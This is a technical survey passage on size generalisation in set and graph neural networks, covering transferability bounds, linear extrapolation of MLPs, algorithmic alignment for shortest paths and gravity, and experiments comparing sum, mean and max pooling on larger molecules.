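Suppose that nature first draws a limit object, such as a probability distribution together with its correct label, and that each training input is a sample of $n$ elements from such an object. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the limit objects, $\mu_n$ that of the samples, and $\hat f$ a transferable model trained on $K$ of them. Levin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

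$$\Big|\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\ell(\hat f(x_i),y_i)-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\,\ell(\hat f(x),y)\Big|\le c_\ell\max(c_f,1)\big(\xi^{-1}(K)+W_1(\mu,\mu_n)\big)+M\sqrt{(2\log2)\,\xi^{-1}(K)^2+\tfrac{2\log(1/\delta)}{K}}.$$

The left side is the gap between the average training loss and the expected loss on infinitely large inputs. The terms on the right are:

- $c_\ell$ and $c_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of the loss and of the trained model. A model that reacts less sharply to changes in its input has a smaller bound.
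- $\xi^{-1}(K)$ falls to zero as the number of training examples grows. It falls more slowly for varied data, because $\xi$ depends on how many small balls it takes to cover all possible inputs and labels.
- $W_1(\mu,\mu_n)$ is the Wasserstein distance, here a measure of how far samples of size $n$ typically are from the objects behind them. Only larger training inputs reduce it.
- $M$ is the largest possible loss.

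Adding more examples of the same small size therefore cannot bring the bound to zero. The bound also limits only the gap between the two losses, so a model that fits the training data badly can satisfy it and be just as bad on large inputs.

The bound gives weak numerical guarantees. For points in $d>2$ dimensions, the guaranteed rate for the Wasserstein term is $n^{-1/d}$, so in 32 dimensions, going from 500 to 4,500 points lowers it by only about 7%. The output of a given mean network converges much faster, because the average of a fixed function over independent points has a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. The bound shrinks more slowly because it has to hold for every function with the same Lipschitz constant.

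### Two experiments on sets

Levin and colleagues trained networks with sum, mean and max aggregation on sets of one size and tested them on larger ones. In one task, they drew the points of each set from a 32-dimensional normal distribution whose variance was increased in one direction by a random amount. The target was the mutual information, a measure of how strongly the coordinates depend on one another. It depends only on the distribution, so it does not change with the size of the sample. In the other task, the points lay on a circle with a random centre and radius, and the target was the largest distance of any point from the origin.

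| | Mutual information | Largest distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training sets | 1,024 sets of 500 points | 4,000 sets of 20 points |
| Test sizes | 500 to 4,500 points | 20 to 200 points |
| Test sets per size | 512 | 1,000 |
| Training runs per model | 10 | 10 |
| Order, best first | Mean, max, sum | Max, mean, sum |

The order matches the theory on both tasks. Mutual information changes little when a few points move, which suits the mean. The largest distance can depend on a single point, which suits the maximum. Levin and colleagues class the sum as aligned with neither target, and its predictions on both tasks were far too large at the largest test size. On the mutual information task, plots of predictions against correct answers looked similar for all three networks at 500 points, the training size, so a test at that size would hardly have revealed the problem. Three related tasks,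 on the entropy or mutual information of other normal distributions, gave similar results.

These experiments isolate the effect of the prior unusually well. Every training set for the first task has 500 points, so the sum is always 500 times the mean, and the two networks can represent the same functions on the training data by rescaling one layer of weights. Fit to the training data therefore cannot distinguish them, and only the built-in aggregation determines how the prediction changes at 4,500 points.

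The same design also puts sum aggregation at a disadvantage, because a network trained on only one set size cannot learn to correct for size. In the study that introduced the mutual information task, networks were trained on sets of 300 to 500 points. A test with such a mixture would show whether a sum network can learn the correction from data, and how far beyond 500 points it would hold. Both experiments also drew data from normal distributions, which have no upper limit, while the bound assumes a limited range of inputs. The experiments therefore illustrate the theory but do not directly test the bound.

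### Graphs with many nodes

Duplicating a graph means replacing each node with two copies that have the same features and connections. Each node then has twice as many neighbours, so a plain sum over them doubles, but the fraction of node pairs with an edge stays the same. Levin and colleagues prove that message passing is transferable if each layer divides this sum by the total number of nodes $n$, the learned functions have bounded slopes, and each message is a function of the neighbour's features times the edge weight.

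The graph experiment by Levin and colleagues shows that transferability is not enough. The target for each node was a weighted triangle density, the number of triangles through the node divided by $n^2$, with weights for edges and node features. They trained networks on graphs of 50 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 2,000. A message-passing network that met the conditions for transferability did poorly because such networks cannot represent triangle counts. A more expressive network that processes the whole matrix of connections gave diverging outputs on larger graphs, even in a normalised version. The best results came from a network they derived from the more expressive one by keeping only operations that are continuous and compatible with duplication.

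Other researchers prove convergence for graphs drawn from a random model, in which each node has a hidden position in a $d$-dimensional space and the probability or weight of an edge depends on the positions of the two nodes it connects. As such a graph grows, the prediction for a node can approach a fixed function of its hidden position. *Convergence of Message-Passing Graph Neural Networks with Generic Aggregation* (Cordonnier, Keriven and colleagues, 2023) proves this for many aggregations with one theorem, which requires that changing a single node has only a small effect on the result. The maximum violates this condition because one node can determine it, so it needed a separate proof.

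Keriven and Viegas (2026), in *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph*, connect this convergence to prediction error. A network trains on one large graph with a label for every node and must then label the nodes of new graphs. They bound its error, beyond the lowest that any transferable predictor could reach, by three parts:

- the transferability error, which is the difference between the expected error at size $n$ and its limit for infinitely large graphs;
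- the estimation error, which arises because the training graph is only one random graph of its size;
- the approximation error, which arises because the network may be unable to represent the best predictor.

If predictions are on average within $r_n$ of their limit, the transferability error is at most a constant times $r_n$. Keriven and Viegas collect values of $r_n$, mostly from earlier proofs. For dense graphs, in which the number of neighbours grows in proportion to $n$, they are, up to a constant:

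| Neighbour aggregation | $r_n$ |
| --- | --- |
| Sum divided by $n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Attention-weighted average | $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$ |
| Maximum | $((\log n)/n)^{1/d}$ |

As the graph grows from 1,000 to 100,000 nodes, the bound for the normalised sum shrinks by a factor of 10. The bound for the maximum shrinks by a factor of about 4 if the hidden positions have three dimensions, and by only 1.5 if they have ten. These are upper bounds, so the maximum may do better in practice. The plain sum is not included because its result generally grows with the number of neighbours instead of converging. Fast convergence is not evidence of accuracy, since a network that always outputs zero converges perfectly.

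None of these rates applies to molecules. Even for sparser graphs, the proofs for the normalised sum require the average number of neighbours to grow at least as fast as $\log n$, whereas an atom has the same few bonds however large the molecule is. The share of atom pairs that are bonded therefore falls as molecules grow, from 6.7% in an unbranched chain of 30 atoms to 3.3% in a chain of 60. *Size Transferability of Graph Convolutional Networks across Sparsity* notes that existing guarantees typically cover only dense graphs or a restricted range of sparsity. It also notes that the classical limit object vanishes for sparse graphs, and proposes a rescaled limit that does not. The results on sets are more useful for molecules because they apply to the readout whatever the number of bonds.

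### Totals such as energy

The energy of two identical molecules far apart is twice the energy of one. Duplication should therefore double the prediction rather than leave it unchanged. Levin and colleagues report no experiment on a total of this kind, but one can infer from their definitions how to treat it. The general definition of compatibility also allows a rule for enlarging the output. If that rule is multiplication by $N/n$, the condition becomes

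$$f_N(\varphi_{N,n}(x))=\frac Nn\,f_n(x).$$

This is the same as requiring that the energy per atom, $f_n(x)/n$, stays unchanged, so a network can predict the energy per atom with a mean readout and multiply it by the number of atoms $N$.

The straight-chain alcohols described earlier show the benefit, because their weight per atom hardly changes with size. Even a model that kept predicting 14.13 per atom, the value for the 30-atom molecule, would estimate the 60-atom molecule's weight as 848 instead of 844, an error of 0.5%.

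A sum readout makes the output proportional to the number of identical molecules only if the layers after it preserve that proportionality. Suppose those layers compute $3s+1$ from a single sum $s$. If one ethanol molecule has $s=14$, the output is 43 for one molecule and 85 for two, instead of 86. An MLP with nonlinear activations and bias terms can deviate far more at sums outside its training range. Many models for atomistic simulation avoid this by predicting the total as a sum of one learned number per atom.

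Multiplying the per-atom output by $N$ to get the total also multiplies its error by $N$. The theory can control the error per atom, because that is the matching norm for the output. An error of 0.01 eV per atom becomes a total error of 0.3 eV for 30 atoms and 6 eV for 600.

### Choosing the rule

The theory requires the user to choose a rule for relating small inputs to large ones, and the target alone may not determine which rule to use. Total energy is also consistent with zero-padding if an empty position contributes nothing. Sum aggregation is then compatible with zero-padding, but the guarantee only loosely limits the error on larger molecules. Padding the 30-atom alcohol leaves 30 atoms of the 60-atom one without a counterpart, so the two are far apart and the permitted error is large. Duplicating the 30-atom alcohol instead gives a set that differs from the 60-atom one in only two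 atoms.

The same reasoning explains why the sum failed on the circles. Adding points at the origin would not change the largest distance, so this target also satisfies both rules. But the larger test sets had all 200 points on the circle, rather than 20 there and 180 at the origin. A designer therefore has to know how the inputs grow as well as how the target changes as they do.

Levin and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling*, make the choice more concrete by comparing random samples of the inputs. Drawing elements with replacement treats an input as unchanged when every element is duplicated. If elements are instead distributed at random over a fixed number of bins and each bin is summed, padding an input with zeros makes no difference. They recommend the first method for point clouds and dense graphs, and the second for sparse graphs and distributions over unlabelled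 items. They stress that either method is appropriate only if inputs at distance zero are equivalent in the application.

New kinds of input need new rules for comparing inputs of different sizes. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) studies networks that take the weights of other networks as input, and it first defines when a narrow network and a wide one count as the same. For some other kinds of input, nobody has a convincing rule. Levin and colleagues give the example of natural language, where it is unclear how to compare texts of different lengths.

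## Theory and tests of what training finds outside its data

Many networks fit the same training data, and the proofs so far do not show which one gradient descent, the standard training method, will find. Xu and colleagues worked this out for simple MLPs in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. MLPs are the learned parts of a graph network, so their result also matters for aggregation.

### How an MLP continues beyond its data

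A ReLU MLP is made of finitely many linear pieces, so along any direction $v$ from the origin, its output at $tv$ is linear in $t$ once $t$ is past the last breakpoint.

That much is true for any weights, but the last breakpoint could lie very far from the data. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues shows that training makes the output nearly straight soon. For a network $f$ with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss, and any $h>0$,

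$$f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)\;\to\;\beta_v\,h\qquad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends only on the direction. A distance $t$ on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to bring the slope within $\varepsilon$ of $\beta_v$.

Suppose an MLP has learned $x^2$ from examples between −1 and 1 and continues in a straight line beyond 1, with the slope of 2 it has there. At $x=3$ it predicts 5 instead of 9. More examples between −1 and 1 would not help, because the architecture causes the straight continuation. When Xu and colleagues trained MLPs on curves such as quadratics and cosines, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly.

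If the target is itself linear, $g(x)=\beta\cdot x$, the straight continuation can be exactly right. Theorem 2 shows that the trained network's predictions converge to $g$ everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the region from which training examples come contains a connected set that every ray from the origin meets. In two dimensions, a ring of points around the origin meets this condition, but points on only one side of the origin do not. One-sided data is not enough even in one dimension, because the function $\max(0,x)$ fits $y=x$ perfectly on positive examples but predicts 0 for every negative $x$.

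Both theorems assume the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps. The weights $\theta$ then barely move from their random starting values $\theta_0$, so the network is practically a linear function of its weights:

$$f(\theta,x)\approx f(\theta_0,x)+\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Training amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, given by $k(x,x')=\mathbb E\,[\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')]$. It selects the function with the smallest norm, in the space that the kernel defines, among all those that fit the data. One can therefore calculate the result of training, but the theory leaves out how ordinary networks develop new internal features during training.

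A network's components also affect how it extrapolates. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek and Whittle, 2025) proves that a single layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer to a common mean and spread, keeps the output of an infinitely wide network bounded however far the input is from the data. A broad class of networks without one can produce extremely large outputs. The bound prevents absurd predictions, but it also prevents the network from following a straight line indefinitely. Layer normalisation in the MLP after a sum readout could therefore stop a model from following a total that keeps growing with the size of the molecule.

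### Linear algorithmic alignment

Outside its training data, then, one can rely on an MLP only for linear functions. Most interesting targets are non-linear, so something other than the MLPs has to supply the non-linearity. Xu and colleagues call this linear algorithmic alignment. Suppose a network would compute the target $f$ exactly if each of its MLPs were replaced with some linear function. They hypothesize that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, there is then a training set, drawn from only part of the input space, from which gradient descent learns a function within $\varepsilon$ of $f$. An earlier version of the idea, algorithmic alignment, required only that the MLPs' tasks be easy to learn, which is enough for interpolation.

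Their main example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the length of the shortest path from a source node to every other node. Each node $v$ holds an estimate $d_v$, and in every round it takes the best offer from its neighbours and itself:

$$d_v^{(k)}=\min_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\big(d_u^{(k-1)}+w_{uv}\big),\qquad w_{vv}=0.$$

An example graph has four nodes $s$, $a$, $b$ and $t$, with edges $s$–$a$ of length 2, $s$–$b$ of length 5, $a$–$b$ of length 1 and $b$–$t$ of length 3. The source $s$ starts at 0 and the other nodes start at 100, which stands for "not yet reached".

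| Round | $s$ | $a$ | $b$ | $t$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

In round 2, node $b$ has four candidate distances: its current 5, 0 + 5 through $s$, 2 + 1 through $a$, and 100 + 3 through $t$. In a graph network with min aggregation, the MLP that computes the messages only has to add a distance and an edge length. Addition is linear, so the network should keep working when the edges are longer than any in training.

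A network with sum aggregation gets 5 + 5 + 3 + 103 = 116 if its messages are these candidates, and the 3 can't be recovered from the sum. Other messages can bring the result closer to 3. For instance, $-\log(e^{-5}+e^{-5}+e^{-3}+e^{-103})$ is 2.76, and multiplying the candidates by a large constant beforehand and dividing the result by it afterwards gets closer still. This requires one MLP to approximate an exponential and another to approximate a logarithm. They can do so over the distances in the training data, but beyond those their outputs continue in straight lines.

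Xu and colleagues tested this on shortest paths and on a simpler task, finding a graph's maximum degree, which is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. The test graphs included sizes, structures, edge weights and node features not seen in training. They measured error as mean absolute percentage error.

| Task | Network | Error within the training range | Error outside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
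| Maximum degree | Sum readout | 6.5% | 70.6% |
| Maximum degree | Max readout | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shortest path | Sum readout | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| Shortest path | Min aggregation and min readout | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The sum networks were already worse inside the training range, so an ordinary validation set would have been enough to identify the better aggregation here. But it would have understated the sum networks' errors outside the range by a factor of 7 to 11. In the mutual information test by Levin and colleagues, by contrast, the networks performed similarly at the training size.

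### Maximum degree and the choice of training graphs

Xu and colleagues proved their hypothesis only for the maximum degree task. If all nodes have the same feature, summing once over neighbours gives each node a multiple of its degree, and a max readout picks the largest, so the MLPs only have to learn linear functions. The successful network needs a maximum only in the readout. It still sums over neighbours, because a mean or maximum there could not count them.

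With a sum readout, the same one-layer network receives only the total of all degrees. A star with 10 leaves and a ring of 10 nodes both have a total of 20, although their maximum degrees are 10 and 2. More layers and non-linear MLPs can separate such graphs within the training range, but Corollary 1, which follows from Theorem 1, states that networks that use sums for both aggregation and readout do not extrapolate well on this task.

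Theorem 3 guarantees success for the max readout if the training graphs are varied enough. For each training graph, let $g$ and $g'$ be the maximum and minimum degree, and let $N^{\max}$ and $N^{\min}$ be the numbers of nodes that have those degrees. The vectors

$$\big(g,\;g',\;g\,N^{\max},\;g'N^{\min}\big)$$

must span all four dimensions. In the NTK regime, a one-layer network with a max readout then learns the maximum degree exactly. A ring of $n$ nodes has the vector $(2,2,2n,2n)$, so a training set of rings covers only two dimensions, however many rings it contains. An unbranched path gives $(2,1,2n-4,2)$, which has the same problem.

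The researchers also trained networks with the right aggregation on one family of graphs at a time. In a 4-regular graph, every node has four neighbours, and in a complete graph, every pair of nodes shares an edge. A ladder is two parallel paths joined by rungs, and an expander is a very well connected graph. The table gives the percentage errors outside the training range.

| Training graphs | Maximum degree, max readout | Shortest path, min aggregation and readout |
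| --- | --- | --- |
| Paths | 94.5 | 33.6 |
| Trees | 0.0 | 19.3 |
| Rings | 6.4 | 13.8 |
| Ladders | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| 4-regular graphs | 12.5 | 0.4 |
| General graphs | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Expanders | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Complete graphs | 0.1 | 8.9 |

A network with the correct built-in aggregation can be off by 94.5% if its training graphs are too uniform. For maximum degree, the families with large errors all violate the condition of Theorem 3. Complete graphs also violate it, since their maximum and minimum degrees are always equal, but networks trained on them did well, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

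For shortest paths, training on very sparse or very dense graphs gave worse results than training on graphs of intermediate density. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extremes lead to degenerate solutions. This is plausible, because paths and trees have only one route between any two nodes, so the network rarely has to choose between routes during training. In a complete graph, a direct edge joins every pair of nodes, and that edge alone is probably often a good answer.

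### Gravity: a correct sum with the wrong inputs

In both tasks above, the sum readout was the wrong operation for the target. The gravity test by Xu and colleagues is more informative about physical priors because in it the sum is right. Several bodies attract one another, and the network must predict each body's velocity a short time $\Delta t$ later. With position $x_i$, velocity $\dot x_i$ and mass $m_i$ for body $i$, and a constant $C$, the answer is approximately

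$$\dot x_i^{\text{new}}\approx\dot x_i+C\,\Delta t\sum_{j\ne i}m_j\,\frac{x_j-x_i}{\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert^3}.$$

The gravitational pulls of the other bodies on a given body add up, just as a network can sum over neighbours. Every body is a node, and every pair shares an edge. In the original version, the node features are mass, position and velocity, so the MLP must learn to compute each pull, including the nonlinear steps of multiplying by a mass and dividing by the cube of a distance.

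The improved version supplies the whole term after the summation sign as a feature of the edge between $i$ and $j$. This gives the network no new information, since it could have calculated the term from the original features. But the network now only has to add up the edge features, multiply by a constant and add the old velocity, which are all linear operations.

| Test | Original features | Force term as edge feature |
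| --- | --- | --- |
| Within the training range | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Unseen masses | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Unseen distances | 11.0% | 1.5% |

With the original features, the error was about five times higher for unseen masses than within the training range, and about nine times higher for unseen distances. As a rough illustration of how a straight-line continuation can fail, gravity falls as $1/r^2$, so a pull of 1 at distance 1 becomes 0.25 at distance 2, where the curve has a slope of −0.25. A network that continued in a straight line from there would predict zero force at distance 3 and a repulsion of 0.25 at distance 4, where the true force is an attraction of about 0.06.

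Summing the contributions correctly is therefore not sufficient for extrapolation, because the total is still wrong if the MLP gets each contribution wrong. The improved version needed nearly the whole law of gravity as an input, which left only a constant and some additions to learn. The result supports the principle of linear alignment, but it also shows how much prior knowledge full alignment can require.

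Both extrapolation tests changed the inputs to each pairwise term. Neither tested more bodies at masses and distances already covered in training. In that case each term would stay within the range of the training data, so the MLP would not need to be linear. Larger molecules often resemble this case, because a carbon atom in a long chain has similar surroundings to one in a short chain. Linearity matters there mainly for whatever comes after the sum, where the values leave the training range.

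### A guarantee for shortest paths at every size

Theorem 3 covers one easy task in the NTK regime. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved a result for Bellman-Ford that needs no assumption about width. If a trained network's loss on a few small graphs is low enough, it must be carrying out the algorithm and will work on graphs of any size. This gives a test for trained networks, but it does not predict where gradient descent ends up.

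Their toy case has only five parameters. With $\sigma$ for the ReLU, a node computes

$$h_v=\sigma\Big(w_2\min_{u\in N(v)}\sigma\big(W_{11}x_u+W_{12}x_{uv}+b_1\big)+b_2\Big),$$

where $x_u$ is the neighbour's current distance, $x_{uv}$ is the edge length, and $N(v)$ here includes $v$ itself. The network performs a Bellman-Ford step whenever $w_2W_{11}=w_2W_{12}=1$ and $w_2b_1+b_2=0$. Many settings satisfy this. With $W_{11}=W_{12}=2$, $b_1=4$, $w_2=\tfrac12$ and $b_2=-2$, for example, the network doubles the candidate distances, adds 4, takes the minimum, halves it and subtracts 2.

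The training set consists of eight paths with one or two edges each. If the error at every node of these paths is below $\varepsilon/20$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, then on every graph the output lies between $(1-\varepsilon)x-\varepsilon$ and $(1+\varepsilon)x+\varepsilon$, where $x$ is the correct result of the step. For example, if every error on the eight paths is below 0.005 ($\varepsilon=0.1$), the prediction is guaranteed to be between 44.9 and 55.1 when the correct distance is 50.

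The proof works because there are only four cases to check. Each of the two ReLUs is either on or off, so the output on any training graph is one of four linear functions of the input. Eight graphs are enough to cover these cases. Low error on all eight requires the ReLUs to be on for most of them, and the resulting linear function can fit only if the parameters nearly satisfy the equations above.

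A network with large MLPs has far more ways to fit a handful of graphs. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty for every non-zero parameter:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=\text{mean absolute error}+\eta\,\lVert\theta\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero parameters and $\eta$ is the price of each. The network has $L$ layers with min aggregation and MLPs of $m$ layers, and it learns $K\le L$ steps of Bellman-Ford. The training set has $M$ reachable nodes in total and includes a specific collection of small graphs, mostly paths with chosen edge lengths. The main theorem assumes that the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its global minimum, with

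$$0<\varepsilon<\eta<\frac{1}{2M(mL+mK+K)}.$$

Then, for every node of every graph with non-negative edge lengths whose sum is below the number that stands for "not yet reached", the network's output $h_v$ satisfies

$$(1-M\varepsilon)\,x_v\le h_v\le(1+M\varepsilon)\,x_v,$$

where $x_v$ is the length of the shortest path with at most $K$ edges.

The proof first shows that $mL+mK+K$ non-zero parameters are enough to carry out the $K$ steps perfectly, then that particular training graphs make it impossible to be accurate with fewer. One graph, a single edge of length 1, requires a non-zero entry in every layer of the update MLPs, and another requires $K$ rounds that use both distances and edge lengths. The minimum loss is therefore $\eta(mL+mK+K)$. An extra parameter would add $\eta$, which is more than the permitted $\varepsilon$, so a network that meets the condition has none. Such a network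 reduces to a chain of $K$ simple updates with two numbers each, and the other training graphs closely constrain these numbers. For two steps, two layers and two-layer MLPs, the count is 10 parameters, and the condition implies $M\varepsilon<1/20$, so every distance is correct to within 5%.

In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues replaced the count of non-zero parameters with the sum of the parameters' absolute values (an $L_1$ penalty), because gradient descent cannot minimise a count. They trained a two-layer network with 64 hidden units on two steps of the algorithm, and added eight extra paths to the training set to make training easier. The 200 test graphs were rings of three and four nodes, complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, and random graphs. The final test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They also report that the penalised network's loss was low enough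 to satisfy the theorem.

Each network ran on larger, sparse random graphs with about five neighbours per node, both once, for two steps, and three times in a row, for six steps.

| Steps and training | Error, 100 nodes | Error, 500 nodes | Error, 1,000 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Two steps, $L_1$ penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Six steps, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
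| Six steps, $L_1$ penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

Even without the sparsity penalty, the error for two steps was about 2% and did not grow with graph size, so min aggregation was enough for reasonable accuracy on large graphs of the kind tested. The penalty mattered more when the network ran repeatedly, since small errors in one pass feed into the next. Repeated runs are essential for large graphs because a two-step network finds only paths of at most two edges. The experiments did not include a sum network, so they measure the benefit of sparsity but not of min aggregation.

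The training graphs here were mostly paths, and Xu and colleagues got an error of 33.6% on shortest paths when they trained on graphs of that kind. Simple training graphs are evidently not a problem if their edge lengths are chosen to expose every wrong solution and a penalty removes unneeded parameters.

### Which algorithms a network can learn

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extended this kind of guarantee to many algorithms. Their main theorem requires a distance between inputs under which every network in the class is Lipschitz continuous. For any radius $r$, finitely many balls of radius $r$ must also cover all possible inputs, including arbitrarily large graphs. The target must be Lipschitz continuous too, and networks whose slopes stay below a known bound $B^*$ must be able to approximate it to any accuracy.

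The training set then consists of the centres $x_i$ of the balls, and the loss includes a penalty when the computed bound $B$ on the network's slope exceeds $B^*$. Any input $x$ is within $r$ of some $x_i$, so the error of the network $f$ against the target $f^*$ is at most

$$|f(x)-f^*(x)|\le B\,r+|f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|+B^*r.$$

A low training loss keeps the middle term and $B$ small, and a small enough $r$ keeps the rest small. The guarantee covers the worst case over all graphs, unlike the average-case bound of Levin and colleagues. But it is often hard to use because the theorem does not provide the training set, and finding suitable balls can require a lot of computation.

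Networks with mean, max, min or normalised sum aggregation meet the conditions. A mean network with $K$ layers can exactly compute $K$ rounds of PageRank, which scores a node's importance using the average score of its neighbours. The error from stopping after $K$ rounds is at most $\xi^K$, where $\xi<1$ is the damping factor. With $\xi=0.85$, 29 layers keep this error below 0.01 on graphs of any size. Min networks can run the Bellman-Ford algorithm and solve problems that reduce to shortest paths. If the number of items has a fixed limit, these include the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items within a weight limit.

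The guarantee does not cover plain sums when the number of neighbours is unlimited. A sum network can compute a node's degree, and if the degree is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, two nodes with different degrees must be at least $1/L$ apart. Complete graphs of growing size contain nodes of infinitely many degrees, so no finite number of small balls can cover them. Atoms have few bonds, so for molecules this obstacle affects only the sum readout. A network may still be able to learn with plain sums, but a finite training set cannot give this kind of guarantee for them.

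Wittig and colleagues prove that standard message passing cannot approximate shortest-path lengths unless the input marks the source node. They also prove that it cannot approximate the cost of a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of edges that connects all nodes, even with one marked node. Each task needs a more expressive kind of network, and a better aggregation cannot make up for the missing information. In their experiments on shortest paths, a network without the marking had test errors between 0.82 and 0.99, while one with it stayed between 0.003 and 0.004 on graphs of 64 to 1,024 nodes.

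The paper also improves on the result of Nerem and colleagues for Bellman-Ford. $K+1$ training paths are enough, and a weighted $L_1$ penalty replaces the count of parameters, so gradient descent can minimise the exact loss in the theorem. If this loss is within $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$ of its minimum, each $K$-step distance $x$ is correct to within $\varepsilon(x+1)$. However, the theorem requires a network with exactly $K$ layers and a single number per aggregated message, and a training set whose edge lengths grow exponentially with $K$. On 1,024-node graphs, the average error was 0.0033 with this penalty, 0.0056 with an ordinary $L_1$ penalty and 0.037 with an $L_2$ penalty, which uses squared parameters. The $L_2$ results varied widely between training runs.

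Neither guarantee for Bellman-Ford ensures that gradient descent reaches a loss that low. Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) make this point about earlier work in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, and give a guarantee that covers training in a different setting. They train many very wide MLPs on the individual instructions of an algorithm, written in bits, and average their predictions. This ensemble then runs at every node of a graph. Using NTK theory, they prove that the network executes the whole algorithm without error, with high probability, if the number of neighbours and the memory per node are bounded. The result covers several algorithms, including Bellman-Ford.

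This network uses sum aggregation. Each node writes its message into its own slot, and the other nearby nodes leave that slot at zero, so the sum delivers all messages without mixing them. With at most $D$ neighbours per node, $D^2+1$ slots are enough, or 17 for $D=4$. The MLP then computes the minimum from the bits. Larger distances do not take the MLP outside its training data because they are new combinations of bits it has already learned to process. The difficulty sum networks have with shortest paths therefore depends on how the numbers are encoded, and a suitable encoding can remove it.

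### Knowing the algorithm in advance

One objection is that someone who knows the algorithm well enough to build it into a network could just run the algorithm. It applies most strongly to the work of Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues, whose training data spell out every instruction. Choosing min aggregation for shortest paths takes much less knowledge, but the designer still has to know that the answer is a minimum over sums.

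Xu and colleagues accept that finding the right non-linearity often requires domain expertise or a search over models, such as learning the aggregation from data. They see transforming the input features as an alternative. If the target can be split into a transformation of the input followed by a simpler function, the transformation can come from domain knowledge, as in the gravity test, or from pretraining on unlabelled data that extend beyond the labelled training set. Antoniuk and colleagues found some evidence against pretraining in chemistry, where it left the error on molecules with rare property values practically unchanged.

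Nerem and colleagues reply that a learned step can serve as a building block in a larger network, for tasks where finding shortest paths is only one part. Wittig and colleagues use familiar algorithms as a controlled setting, since the correct answer is known for inputs of every size, and likewise do not propose to replace classical algorithms where these are available. They hope the lessons will help with optimisation problems that have no known efficient algorithm, or whose algorithm is hard to integrate into a trainable system.

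These replies justify the research, but they leave open how well alignment works with partial knowledge, which is the usual situation in chemistry. Molecular weight is an exception, because a sum readout leaves only a linear function of the atom types to learn. A chemist may know that a molecule's energy is roughly the sum of contributions from its parts without knowing a formula for those contributions. The gravity network with its original features likewise had the sum built in but had to learn the formula for each contribution, and its errors stayed low only for masses and distances like those in its training data.

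## Experiments that test sum, mean and max pooling on larger molecules

Molecular weight is a convenient first test of the readout because it is exactly the sum of the atoms' weights, and the correct answer is known for a molecule of any size. Schweidtmann and colleagues began with it and then tested twelve properties from quantum chemistry. In both tests, they trained networks with different readouts, which chemists usually call pooling functions, on small molecules and compared their errors on larger ones.

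### The weight of longer alkanes

Alkanes contain only carbon and hydrogen, with no rings or double bonds. An alkane with $n$ carbon atoms has $2n+2$ hydrogens, whether or not its chain branches. Schweidtmann and colleagues took about 2,300 alkanes with 1 to 60 carbons from the public database PubChem and calculated their weights. They randomly split those with up to 30 carbons into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets. They used the larger alkanes as a separate test set, whose range is "more than 30" carbons in the paper's text but 35 to 60 in a figure caption.

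Each carbon atom is a node whose only feature is its number of hydrogens. The network runs three rounds of message passing with sums over neighbours, uses vectors of 64 numbers, and has a four-layer MLP after the readout. The table shows the mean absolute error in g/mol, averaged over ten training runs for each readout.

| Readout | Alkanes with up to 30 carbons | Larger alkanes |
| --- | --- | --- |
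| Sum | 0.06 | 6.5 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 63 |
| Maximum | 31 | 213 |

A CH₂ group weighs 14 g/mol, so on the larger alkanes the mean-pooling network was off by the weight of four to five CH₂ groups on average, and the sum-pooling network by less than half the weight of one.

A short calculation shows where an error of this size could come from. It is an illustration and uses only the input features, not the vectors that a trained network computes. The average number of hydrogens per carbon is

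$$\frac{2n+2}{n}=2+\frac2n,$$

so, as with the alcohols described earlier, the mean reveals the size of the molecule only through $1/n$. For 29 carbons the average is 2.069, and for 30 it is 2.067. The weight is $W(n)=14.027\,n+2.016$. As a function of $u=1/n$ it is $14.027/u+2.016$, a curve that gets steeper and steeper as $u$ approaches zero. The training data end at $u=1/30$.

Suppose the network has learned this curve perfectly up to 30 carbons and then continues in a straight line, as ReLU networks tend to do outside their data. Its prediction for a larger alkane is then

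$$\hat W(n)=W(30)+14.027\left(30-\frac{900}{n}\right),$$

and the error is

$$W(n)-\hat W(n)=14.027\,\frac{(n-30)^2}{n}.$$

This gives errors of 10 g/mol at 35 carbons, 70 at 45 and 210 at 60. The measured average error of 63 matches the formula's value at about 44 carbons. The straight line's prediction also stays below 844 g/mol however long the alkane is, and 844 g/mol is the true weight of the alkane with 60 carbons.

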